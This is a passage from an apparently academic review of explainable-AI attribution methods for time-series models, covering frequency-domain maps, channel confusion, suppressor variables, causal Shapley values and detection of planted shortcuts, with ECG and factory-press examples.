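Suppose a voltage of 3 has a score of 0.6 and is the sum of 2 from a slow wave and 1 from a fast one. The score is split in the same proportion, so the slow wave receives 0.4 and the fast wave 0.2. A wave whose value has the opposite sign to the voltage receives a negative share. The frequency scores add up to the same total as the time scores.

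Vielhaben and colleagues first compared time and frequency maps on a task with a known answer. A small network was 99.9% accurate at identifying which of four frequencies were present in a series of 2,560 steps. The time map was nearly uniform, but in the frequency map, 94% of the positive score fell on the right frequencies, or 80% when the series were noisier. Integrated Gradients did equally well with the same extra layer. The plain gradient reached only 51%, because it measures how sensitive the output is to each frequency without accounting for how much of that frequency the series contains.

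A network that classified speakers as male or female from recordings of spoken digits had a time map that was roughly uniform wherever the voice was loud, but the frequency map showed that it used the pitch of the voice and its overtones. A second network, trained on the frequencies themselves, was more accurate, at 98% against 92%. But for female speakers it also relied on noise at 18 to 20 Hz, far below the frequencies of any voice.

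In another test, a network was trained with noise added to the recordings of the word "zero". It then labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero" whatever the speaker said. The only sign of this in the time map was high scores in the silences before and after the word. A careful reader might have become suspicious, but could not have told what the model was picking up in the silence. In the frequency map, the scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

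The heartbeat result is more surprising because nobody had planted anything in the data. The network sorted single heartbeats from a public database into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For a typical normal beat, the time map marked the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope. The frequency map assigned much of the score to frequency zero, the mean of the signal. The mean had the highest score in 44.3% of all test recordings and in an even larger share of the normal beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the mean instead of the features cardiologists use.

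The conclusion about the mean is less certain than the one about noise, because the researchers checked the network's behaviour directly for noise but inferred it from the map for the mean. LRP scores grow with the amplitude of a component, so a recording that lies mostly above zero can have a high score at frequency zero simply because its mean is large. The mean may also carry some medical information. The researchers padded each beat to 1.5 seconds, so a shorter beat has more padding, which can change its mean. Adding a constant to each recording and watching the output would show how much the network depends on the mean.

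### Testing whether two maps show the same pattern

An analyst with a time map and a frequency map needs to know whether they show one pattern twice or two different patterns. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, propose a test that rests on the uncertainty principle. In physics, this principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. For a series, it means that no pattern can be both brief in time and narrow in frequency. If a series of $N$ steps has $N_t$ values other than zero, and its Fourier transform has $N_f$, then

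$$N_t N_f \ge N$$

In a series of 1,000 steps, a pattern that lasts 10 steps needs at least 100 frequencies. If the time map marks 10 steps and the frequency map marks only 5 frequencies, no single pattern can fit both maps, so they presumably mark different patterns.

Real maps hardly ever contain exact zeros, which would make both counts equal to $N$ every time. Rezaei and colleagues therefore use a more tolerant bound that Donoho and Stark proved in 1989:

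$$N_t N_f \ge N\big(1 - (\epsilon_t + \epsilon_f)\big)^2$$

The algorithm first scales each map so that the squares of its scores add up to 1. It then keeps the $N_t$ highest scores in the time map and computes $\epsilon_t$, the square root of the sum of the squared scores it drops. It treats the frequency map the same way. Suppose keeping 10 time steps leaves an error of 0.1 and keeping 20 frequencies leaves an error of 0.2. The bound is $1{,}000 \times 0.7^2 = 490$, but the product of 10 and 20 is 200, so the maps violate it. The algorithm tries every pair of cutoffs and reports a violation if any pair breaks the bound.

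To check the test against a known answer, the researchers built series with a 20-step shapelet, a characteristic frequency, or both. Half of the training series had only the shapelet and the other half only the frequency, so an accurate model had to learn both. The table gives the percentage of series whose maps violated the bound, for one class of the artificial series that contained both patterns and for two real tasks. The real tasks were forecasting Australian electricity demand and telling adults' ECGs from newborns'. DeepLIFT does not work with the temporal convolutional network.

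| Data | Model | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Plain gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, both patterns | Fully connected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | ResNet | 76 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 98 |
| | InceptionTime | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| | Temporal convolutional | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| | Transformer | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Electricity demand | Fully connected | 53 | 58 | 55 | 0 | 100 |
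| | ResNet | 89 | 95 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| | InceptionTime | 51 | 84 | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| | Temporal convolutional | – | 39 | 35 | 0 | 100 |
| | Transformer | 57 | 48 | 58 | 0 | 99 |
| Adult or newborn ECG | Fully connected | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| | ResNet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | InceptionTime | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| | Temporal convolutional | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| | Transformer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

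A time map can be inadequate even where the table shows a zero. The fully connected network was at least 90% accurate on series with only the shapelet and 100% accurate on series with only the frequency, so it could use either. But the frequency raised its output about three times as much as the shapelet did. When a series contained both, the wave dominated even the time map and hid the shapelet. In the class shown in the table, ResNet and InceptionTime responded about equally to the two patterns, and DeepLIFT's maps violated the bound for about three quarters of the series. For InceptionTime's other class, the frequency had the stronger effect, and DeepLIFT's violation rate was only 8%. Rezaei and colleagues say that the absence of a violation is inconclusive.

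The plain gradient did not violate the bound on any dataset. The researchers suspect this is because it has no baseline. Setting a strong frequency to zero changes the series a lot, so methods with a zero baseline favour the strong frequency over the many weak ones that make up a shapelet. The gradient does not account for a frequency's strength, so it marks all of them and its frequency map stays wide.

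LIME's rates arise instead because its linear model can use only a few inputs, which makes its maps sparse in every domain. On one artificial series, its time map marked a few scattered steps of a wave that filled the whole series. When the researchers combined 100 runs with different random seeds, the map showed the entire wave and the violation disappeared. They therefore disregard LIME's rates.

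The LIME case also weakens their claim that a violation is enough to show that the maps mark different features. A violation proves only that the two maps are not Fourier transforms of each other. Concluding that they mark different features assumes that each map is about as wide as the pattern it marks, and a method that prefers sparse maps breaks this assumption.

Individual examples also support the claim. For forecasts of pedestrian numbers and of temperature in Los Angeles, the time map marked the last step before the forecast, and the frequency map marked a regular cycle. A forecaster would expect a model to use both. For recordings from adults and newborns, the time map marked a local irregularity, and the frequency map marked the mean. The mean differed considerably between the two groups because nobody had normalised the recordings.

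The third example uses the brightness of stars. For a pair of stars that eclipse each other, the time map marked the two eclipses. The frequency map gave one frequency a strongly negative score. When the researchers removed this frequency, crests appeared between the eclipses and the brightness curve began to look like that of a pulsating star, the other class in the comparison. The model was therefore also sensitive to the flat stretches between the eclipses, which the time map had not marked.

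Violations can also reveal model behavior that the designers did not intend. InceptionTime's DeepLIFT maps violated the bound for over 40% of the artificial series in which only a shapelet determined the class. The frequency map marked a wave that the researchers had added at random and that carried no information about the class. Tests with pure waves showed that the network's filters could respond to a strong wave at one frequency much as they did to a weak wave at another. The map was therefore correct to mark the uninformative wave, because the network did react to it.

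### Trends and mixed sources

Frequencies are only one way to describe a series. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to any transform that is invertible and differentiable. They draw the straight path from the baseline to the input in the new domain and collect gradients there:

$$R_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z' + \alpha(z - z')}\, d\alpha$$

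Here $z'$ is the transformed baseline. Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, so the method treats the real and imaginary parts as two inputs and adds their scores. The scores of all the coefficients still sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues also derive the same scores by spreading the time scores over the frequencies, as DFT-LRP does. But that derivation divides by $x_n - x'_n$, so it fails wherever the series equals its baseline, such as at zero volts when the baseline is zero. Computing the gradients in the frequency domain avoids this problem. A flat ST segment at zero volts is a sum of waves that cancel out, and each wave can still receive its own score.

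They checked the method on a network that they built by hand from two filters, one for slow waves and one for fast waves. For a single wave, the network outputs the amplitude times the filter's gain, divided by $\pi$, and the frequency map gave the wave exactly this score. The time map of the same network marked points at regular intervals, and a reader could hardly guess from them that the network contained two filters.

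One example is a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist, where arm movements add their own rhythms to the signal. In one recording, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the map marked the true heart rate and twice that rate. In another, where the error was about 27 beats per minute, it marked frequencies unrelated to the heart. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 for randomly chosen frequencies and 10 for the top 3% of time steps. The random frequencies are a better comparison than the time steps, because removing a frequency alters the whole recording while removing a time step alters one point.

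One example with a trend used TimesFM, a large forecasting model, on a series with exponential growth and a seasonal cycle. The attribution map over time steps mostly highlighted the last few steps. Separate scores for the trend and the seasonal cycle showed that, for distant forecasts, the trend's contribution was 21% too small, which explained most of the error. The seasonal contribution was only about 5% off.

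Channels can also mix several sources. Each electrode in a brain recording picks up brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. The researchers applied a transform that separates statistically independent sources to a seizure detector's input. In their example, the source with most of the seizure activity had the highest score. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the estimated seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random source.

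All of this requires the analyst to pick the right transform. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a clean but misleading map. No transform was best on every dataset. On epilepsy data, a map based on the cepstrum (computed from the logarithm of the frequency spectrum) scored far better than a Fourier map in a perturbation test, but the Fourier map did better on sensor data from wafer manufacturing.

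Several things that a heart classifier could use would remain hard to find even with both a time map and a frequency map:

- The delay between the P wave and the QRS complex is neither a time step nor a frequency. A time map might mark both waves without revealing that the model measures the gap between them.
- DFT-LRP adds up the scores of a frequency's real and imaginary parts, so a high score does not tell whether the model uses the wave's amplitude or its phase.
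- Applied to each lead separately, DFT-LRP cannot show that the model compares leads, as Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge.
- A frequency map does not show when a wave occurred. Cutting the series into windows restores some of the timing but blurs the frequencies. In the four-frequency task, windows of a tenth of the series reduced the share of the score on the right frequencies from 94% to 36%.

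### Two copies of the same evidence

A map can also hide a brief and obvious pattern if the series contains it twice. Suppose a series has two identical spikes of height 1 and the model's output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Removing either spike alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, even though removing both drops the output to 0. The gradient is also 0, since a slight change to either spike has no effect. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each spike a score of one half.

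*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in forecasting. It scores each input value by how much that value reduces the forecast's squared error. Suppose the true value is 1 and the model predicts it by averaging two copies of the same input, each equal to 1. Replacing one copy with 0 gives a forecast of 0.5 and an error of 0.25. Replacing both gives an error of 1. Removing one copy at a time therefore credits each with 0.25, which leaves out half of their joint value. The Shapley value averages the gain from adding a copy first, 0.75, with the gain from adding it second, 0.25. Each copy gets 0.5, so the scores add up to the full value of 1. Because the calculation uses the true value, it can explain a forecast's error only once the outcome is known.

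Heart recordings are repetitive, with about ten beats in each of the twelve leads. If one raised ST segment is enough for the heart classifier, covering the beats one at a time may give every beat a score of zero, because the others remain. Sharing the credit fairly is correct but dilutes it again, since each of 120 equivalent segments would receive less than 1% of the total, spread further over its time steps. An analyst who suspects this can cover the ST segments in all beats and leads together and measure how far the output falls.

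Some methods mark only one of two copies of the same information. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a test on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the full output. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the input that preserves the output, tended to mark only one patch. Most other methods marked both, which seems correct, but some of them, including Guided Backpropagation, also marked a patch that had no influence on the output.

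## How a map can highlight inputs that carry no information

Maps of time series also give high scores to inputs that carry no information about the label. Many maps highlight the right moment but mark channels that contain only noise then. If the model subtracts one channel from another to remove noise, a map can also mark the subtracted channel, even though it is unrelated to the label. Researchers disagree about whether marking that channel is a mistake because they disagree about what a score should mean.

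### The right moment in the wrong channels

Ismail and colleagues built the first benchmark to systematically test whether maps confuse time steps with channels. Each of their artificial series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, and every channel starts as noise that is independent of the other channels. They then added 1 to every point in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the points in that region carry information about the class. In some datasets the region is a box in the middle, and in others the box moves from one series to the next. The region can also be a brief window across most channels, or a few channels over most time steps. In two designs, the class depends on where the region lies. Combining ten designs with seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets.

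They trained two versions of the LSTM, a temporal convolutional network, and a Transformer, then computed maps with ten methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, so failure to learn the task does not explain the poor maps.

The researchers compared each map with the region, but an accurate network may not need every informative point, so they also tested how much accuracy depended on the highest-scoring points. They selected the highest-scoring points that together made up 10% of the total score, then 20%, and so on. Each time, they replaced the selected points with new draws from the same noise process and recorded how far accuracy fell. They also calculated precision, the share of the selected score that lay on informative points, and recall, the share of the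 informative points' score that the selection included.

The maps were better at finding time steps than channels. Within an informative time step they marked most channels, so recall across channels was very high and precision very low. On some designs, many combinations of network and method did not find the informative points. For the LSTM, masking the points a map ranked highest did not have a clearly different effect than masking points in random order. The type of network affected precision and recall more than anything else, and no attribution method was clearly better than the others.

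This fault would matter in the heart example because a cardiologist identifies which wall of the heart is in danger by the leads in which the ST segment rises. If the classifier relies on three leads but the map marks the ST segment in all twelve, the cardiologist cannot tell from the map which wall the classifier's evidence concerns.

The same methods produced much cleaner maps when Ismail and colleagues gave each series to an image network as a picture. They also rearranged pictures of handwritten digits into series with 1, 2 or 28 channels. For the temporal convolutional network, the maps were readable with one channel but hard to interpret with two or 28. They conclude that attribution methods fail when time and channels are both present, but leave the mathematical reason open.

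One possible reason is that the first filters of a temporal convolutional network combine all the channels, and ordinary training doesn't force their weights on noisy channels to be exactly zero. If later layers respond mainly to the informative time steps, a small change to any channel at those steps will change the output. The map would then be accurate, because the network does react slightly to noise. The benchmark does not rule this out, because its designers know where they put the information but not how strongly each network reacts to the other points. The same doubt applies to the uninformative articles that Zhou and colleagues' rationale models selected. An analyst could settle the question by changing only the noisy channels and measuring how much the output changes.

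Ismail and colleagues warn against treating every time series as an image, because accuracy often suffers. Joining the channels end to end into one long series may be an easier way to avoid this problem. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that this worked as well as classifiers designed for several channels. They also judged the popular synthetic datasets they used unsuitable for time series analysis, which is a reason to be careful with results from artificial data.

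### Scoring time steps and channels separately

Since the maps find time steps more reliably than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), can be added to any attribution method. "Saliency" is another word for attribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$ for the series $X$.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the relevance of that time step. Repeat this for every time step.
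3. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The total is the relevance of that channel. At all other time steps, every channel gets a relevance of zero.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the final score.

If $\bar X$ is the series with time step $t$ set to zero, then

$$\Delta^{\text{time}}_t = \sum_{j,u} \big|R_{j,u}(X) - R_{j,u}(\bar X)\big|, \qquad R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta^{\text{time}}_t \times \Delta^{\text{channel}}_{i,t}$$

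A noisy channel at an informative time step should now get a low score, because removing that channel alone barely changes the map.

TSR improved some maps but did not solve the problem. For gradient maps of the temporal convolutional network, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative box was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Precision alone was still below 0.4 in both cases. TSR did not improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP. Both add random noise to the input, and Ismail and colleagues suspect this is why SmoothGrad did not benefit.

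TSR is also slow, because it computes a new map for every time step and every channel it tests. Without a threshold, one recording from the heart classifier would need about 13,000 maps, 1,000 for the time steps and 12,000 for the individual points. A faster version removes each channel over the whole recording instead of at each time step. It would need 1,012 maps, but it gives a channel the same relevance at every time step.

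Later evidence from real data is mildly favourable to TSR. In *WinTSR*, Islam and Fox (2024) compared eleven methods on forecasts of electricity use and road traffic and on predictions of whether hospital patients would die. TSR combined with Integrated Gradients ranked fourth, third and fifth on the three datasets, while Integrated Gradients alone ranked sixth, fourth and eighth. But simple ablation, which occludes one value at a time, ranked second on all three. Their own variant of TSR, which measures changes in the model's output instead of changes in a map, ranked first on all three and ran 32 to 367 times faster.

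These rankings come from perturbation tests, because nobody knows which points in the real data are informative. The rankings therefore do not show whether TSR stops maps from marking the wrong channels. *EXCODER* (2026) also criticizes TSR for scoring individual time points, which may obscure dependencies within a longer stretch of the series.

### A channel that the model subtracts

In the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues, the noise in each channel is independent of the noise in every other, so a network gains nothing from an uninformative channel. But in real recordings, a patient's breathing can make the voltage in several leads drift up and down together. A lead that shows no sign of the disease may still record this drift, and a model can use it to remove the drift from a lead that does.

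Suppose the label depends only on a signal $s$, and the drift $d$ is unrelated to it. Channel 1 records the signal plus the drift, channel 2 records only the drift, and the model subtracts one from the other:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Channel 2 is a suppressor variable. Alone, it predicts the label no better than guessing. Channel 1 alone predicts the label imperfectly because the drift obscures the signal, but with both channels the model recovers the signal exactly.

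If the signal is 1 and the drift is 3, channel 1 is 4, channel 2 is 3, and the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2 at every point on the path from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies these gradients by the channel values and gives scores of 4 and −3. The scores add up to the output, as they should, but channel 2, which is unrelated to the label, has 3/7, or 43%, of the absolute score. Occlusion with zeros and Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same scores because the model is linear. Channel 2's share grows as the recording gets noisier. With a drift of 30, the scores would be 31 and −30, and channel 2 would have 49%.

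The jolt from the cardiac centre is a shortcut because it correlates with infarction in the training data. The drift in channel 2 has no such correlation, so it is not a shortcut, but it would look the same on a heatmap. A reader who sees a bright drift channel might suspect a shortcut and reject a good model, or conclude that the channel contains a sign of the disease.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculate how popular methods treat a more general version of this problem. One input contains the label, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The other contains only noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. The most accurate classifier is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights in the ratio

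$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

The suppressor gets a nonzero weight whenever the noises are correlated. If $c = 0.8$ and $\sigma_1$ is 2.5 times $\sigma_2$, its weight is twice as large as that of the informative input. An analyst who kept only the top-ranked input would then keep the suppressor and drop the informative input. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. A simple perturbation test does too, so their maps might pass it.

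A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero, because they take into account how the inputs vary together in the training data. The simplest, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

In the drift example, the output equals the signal, so channel 1 gets a score equal to the signal's variance. Channel 2 gets zero because the drift and the signal are unrelated. These scores describe the whole dataset, not a single recording.

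*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on 100 simulated datasets of 64-pixel images. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the label occupied the upper left and upper right. Even when the linear classifiers were nearly perfect, LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods gave substantial scores to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. Some methods scored it much higher than the lower left corner, which contained only the signal. The covariance method almost always separated the informative pixels from the rest.

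Researchers who study brain recordings already know this problem from linear models. According to *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, these models often put weight on sources with no relevant brain signal to cancel correlated noise, so the study converts the weights with the covariance method before interpreting them. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* describes a similar problem in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An electrode's weight may reflect its importance for the task, noise that the model needs to filter out, or both.

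The same uncertainty arises with large networks. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) describes a network that predicts from EEG how pleasant or unpleasant a person's emotion is. The map marks electrodes near the muscles of the face and neck, and most of these electrodes do not match earlier findings about emotion. The map does not show whether the network uses brain activity, uses muscle activity that accompanies the emotion, or subtracts muscle noise from other electrodes.

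### What a score should mean

Researchers disagree about whether channel 2's score of −3 in the drift example is an error, though not about the arithmetic. Wilming and colleagues distinguish two meanings of importance that people often confuse. An input can be important because it influences the model's decision, or because it has a statistical relationship with the label.

The argument for influence is that an attribution map should describe the model, and the model in the example depends on channel 2. If the electrode falls off and channel 2 reads zero, the output jumps from 1 to 4. An engineer whose map gave the channel a score of zero would not learn that the classifier needs this lead, or that it could fail at a hospital whose recorders filter the drift out of only one of the two leads. Wilming and colleagues accept that influence can be useful for debugging. *Benchmarking EEG feature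 families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (2026) interprets its scores this way, as describing what the fitted model uses and not a physiological difference between groups.

The argument for association is that people who see a highlighted brain region usually take it to be related to the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the main uses of attribution maps depend on this assumption. Doctors compare maps with medical knowledge, scientists look for new signs of disease, and others look for something to change to improve an outcome. A suppressor misleads all of them. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and the map will mark age. A doctor may then conclude that age is a risk factor,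 or that the model is wrong because age is known to be irrelevant.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want attribution methods to have the "statistical association property", which means that an input gets a significant score only if it is statistically associated with the label. They also want researchers to define the question an explanation should answer before they design a method. A regulator who worries about discrimination, a doctor who worries about shortcuts and a developer who wants to delete unused inputs need different information, and no current method provides all of it.

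The premise about readers is the weakest part of the case for association. A caption could explain that the scores describe influence, not a link with the disease, without any change to the scores. But Haufe and colleagues also give an argument that applies to readers who understand this. A hiring model may use an applicant's sex to remove the effect of sex from another input. If an auditor saw the high score and deleted sex as an input, the model's decisions would depend on sex more than before. Similarly, in the drift example, channel 2 cancels the drift, and deleting that channel would leave an output of $s + d$, which varies with the drift.

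The example also shows that "influence" is ambiguous. If the patient breathes more deeply and the drift rises from 3 to 5, the channels read 6 and 5, and the output is still 1. If someone changes only the number in channel 2 from 3 to 5, the output falls to −1. Integrated Gradients and occlusion measure the effect of changing one channel while the other stays fixed. Ordinary breathing always changes both channels in this example, so these methods are suitable for testing the effect of a broken electrode but not the effect of a change in the patient's breathing.

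The definition based on association has problems of its own. Add a third channel that contains a clean copy of the signal, and suppose the model happens to ignore it. If the signal has a variance of 1, the scores for the recording above are:

| Channel | Contents | Reading | Integrated Gradients | Covariance with the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal and drift | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Drift | 3 | −3 | 0 |
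| 3 | Signal, ignored by the model | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The covariance method does not mark the suppressor, but it marks a channel that the model does not use. In a heart recording, where all twelve leads show the same beat, it could mark many leads that the model does not use. It could also mark the jolt when the classifier ignores it, because the jolt is correlated with infarction and therefore with the output of any good infarction classifier. This would be a false alarm for an auditor looking for shortcuts. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the inputs that both kinds of map mark. In this example that would leave channel 1, but the engineer would no longer see that the model needs channel 2.

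Association also fails as a criterion when inputs are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. Together the tosses determine the label, but neither alone is associated with it, so neither could receive a significant score under the statistical association property.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, address a problem of this kind, in which a third input helps only by removing noise. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one prediction, then applies a version of the covariance method to similar examples. It uses covariance with the fitted model's output because covariance with the label would explain the task rather than the model. In their artificial problem, PatternLocal gives the noise input an attribution of zero and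 credits the other two inputs, even though neither is associated with the label on its own. They tested the method on images, including brain scans with artificial lesions, but not on time series.

### Bringing in causal knowledge

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) argue that data alone cannot show how inputs work together without sometimes crediting a suppressor. Looking at each input by itself avoids this error but misses combinations like the coin tosses. Martin and Haufe propose using knowledge of what causes what.

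Their main example is a blood test for diabetes in patients who have eaten breakfast. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$, which is 1 or 0:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. Suppose the glucose reading is 129. A healthy patient who ate 110 grams of carbohydrates would have an expected reading of $85 + 44 = 129$, and so would a diabetic patient who ate 10 grams, since $85 + 4 + 40 = 129$. For a given reading, diabetes is therefore much less likely if the patient ate a large breakfast, because the breakfast explains the high glucose. Standard Shapley values, calculated from the probability of diabetes given the observed inputs, give large breakfasts negative scores. A careless reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

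When a Shapley calculation adds an input, Martin and Haufe call the inputs already present the context. Their method, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, treats the context as if someone had set its values by intervention:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the context, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that an outside intervention fixes the values in $S$. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 129 directly, the reading would no longer carry information about breakfast or diabetes. Knowing the size of the breakfast would then not help predict diabetes, so its score is zero. The credit for removing the noise moves from breakfast, the suppressor, to glucose, because the doctor can still subtract the meal's expected effect from the glucose reading.

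Martin and Haufe also simulated a case in which a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes and patients have two blood sugar measurements. Standard Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, while cc-Shapley showed it raising the risk. They then tested cc-Shapley on protein concentrations in cells, using a published diagram of causes. Its values were closer than standard Shapley values to the relationship between each protein alone and the target.

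The method requires a correct causal diagram, which usually takes expert knowledge to draw. It also requires two fitted models for every combination of an input and a context. Even with each of the twelve ECG leads treated as a single input, there would be 24,576 combinations. Treating every time step as an input would create far too many combinations to fit. The diagram would also make little sense, because the 400th time step may fall on a QRS complex in one patient and on a T wave in another.

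A more basic limitation for auditing a trained classifier is that the formula for cc-Shapley contains the label $Y$ but not the classifier's output $f(x)$. It measures how informative the inputs are about the disease, using models fitted for that purpose. If the jolt predicts infarction in the data, cc-Shapley can give it a high score even if the heart classifier doesn't use it.

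## Whether attributions reveal shortcuts in time series

Several groups have planted shortcuts in time series and checked whether attribution scores reveal them. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, used a small spike at the first time step as the shortcut. They took 40 two-class datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series, and added the spike to every training series of one class, leaving the other class and all the test series unchanged. Then they trained a standard network, ResNet18, once on the original data and once on the altered data.

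Each series in the GunPoint dataset records a hand either drawing a gun or pointing a finger. The spike cut test accuracy on this dataset from 90% to 49%, about what a network would score if it put every series without a spike in the other class. Zhou and colleagues had to randomise the labels to force a network to use their mark, but the GunPoint network came to rely on the spike even though the hand movement still distinguished the two classes. Ibarra and colleagues judged damage by the loss on the test series (the measure of error that training reduces), and found clear damage in at least 24 of the 40 datasets.

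### Finding the spike from averaged gradients

Their detection method needs only the trained network and its training data. It averages the gradient of the loss $L$ over all $n_c$ training series of a class $c$:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|, \qquad \mathrm{SAG}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the value of series $i$ at time step $t$. The Shortcut Aggregate Gradient (SAG) score is the highest time step's share of the total. The method probably works because it averages the gradients before taking the absolute value. A hand movement starts a little earlier in one series than in the next, so its gradients at a given time step can be positive in some series and negative in others, and they partly cancel. The spike is always in the same place, so its gradients can add up. If all 150 time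 steps of GunPoint had equal averages, the score would be 1/150, or about 0.007. For the class with the planted spike, it rose from 0.036 to 0.218.

Ibarra and colleagues flag a class as having a shortcut when it scores above 0.15. This rule flagged 19 of the 24 classes with a planted shortcut and none of the 24 datasets in their original form. This is good evidence that gradients can expose at least this kind of shortcut in a time series.

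The test was easy, though, because every spike was at the same time step, and the method depends on that. A spike at a random time step in each series would spread its gradients over many time steps, and the score might stay low. Genuine evidence at a fixed time step could also raise the score, for example the QRS peak in heart recordings that have been cut and aligned beat by beat. Ibarra and colleagues tested neither case.

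They also left out the 16 datasets in which the spike did no clear harm. The network may have ignored the spike in some of these, so including them would have shown whether the score stays low when a shortcut is available but unused.

The threshold of 0.15 is another weak point. It lies just above the highest score on the original data, which was 0.1457 for one class of a dataset on electricity demand in Italy, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing it. A threshold of 0.11 would have caught 21 planted classes but also flagged the Italian dataset. A single threshold also makes little sense for datasets of very different lengths. The Italian dataset has only 24 time steps, so its score can never fall below 1/24, or 0.042, while a dataset on the movement of worms has 900 time steps and had original scores around 0.01.

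In four datasets, the score also exceeded the threshold for the class without the spike. Ibarra and colleagues count these results as errors, but the results may be correct, because a network that looks for a spike at the first time step does so for both classes.

### A metal press that runs at different speeds

The spike was artificial, but Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a real factory press in *Right on Time* and published them as the dataset P2S. The press forms sheet metal parts, and a sensor above the punch records the force during each stroke as a series of 4,096 time steps. The task is to tell defective runs from normal ones. The engineers produced defects by changing the stiffness of the springs that hold the metal down, which made the parts tear.

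The press ran at six speeds, from 80 to 225 strokes a minute. Speed does not affect the quality of the parts, but a faster press changes the friction and hits harder, and both alter the force curve. The researchers trained on normal runs at the three lowest speeds and defective runs at the three highest, then tested on the opposite pairing. Speed therefore affects the curve naturally, but the researchers created the correlation between speed and the label by selecting the runs.

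A fully convolutional network reached 66% on the test data, with a standard deviation of 14 points over five training runs. When the training data contained normal and defective runs at the same speeds, it reached 95%. A network that used only speed would have misclassified almost every test stroke, so the fully convolutional network seems to have also learned something about the defects.

Maps from Integrated Gradients showed high scores in two regions in the middle of the stroke, where the press begins and finishes drawing the metal into shape. An expert knew from the physics of the press that the force in these regions varies with speed. After the researchers trained the network to ignore them, accuracy rose to 78%. New maps showed that the network still focused on wrong regions. The researchers then trained it to also ignore the moments when the plate that holds the metal touches down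 and lifts off, and accuracy reached 82%. This last gain is smaller than the variation of 5 to 6 points between training runs.

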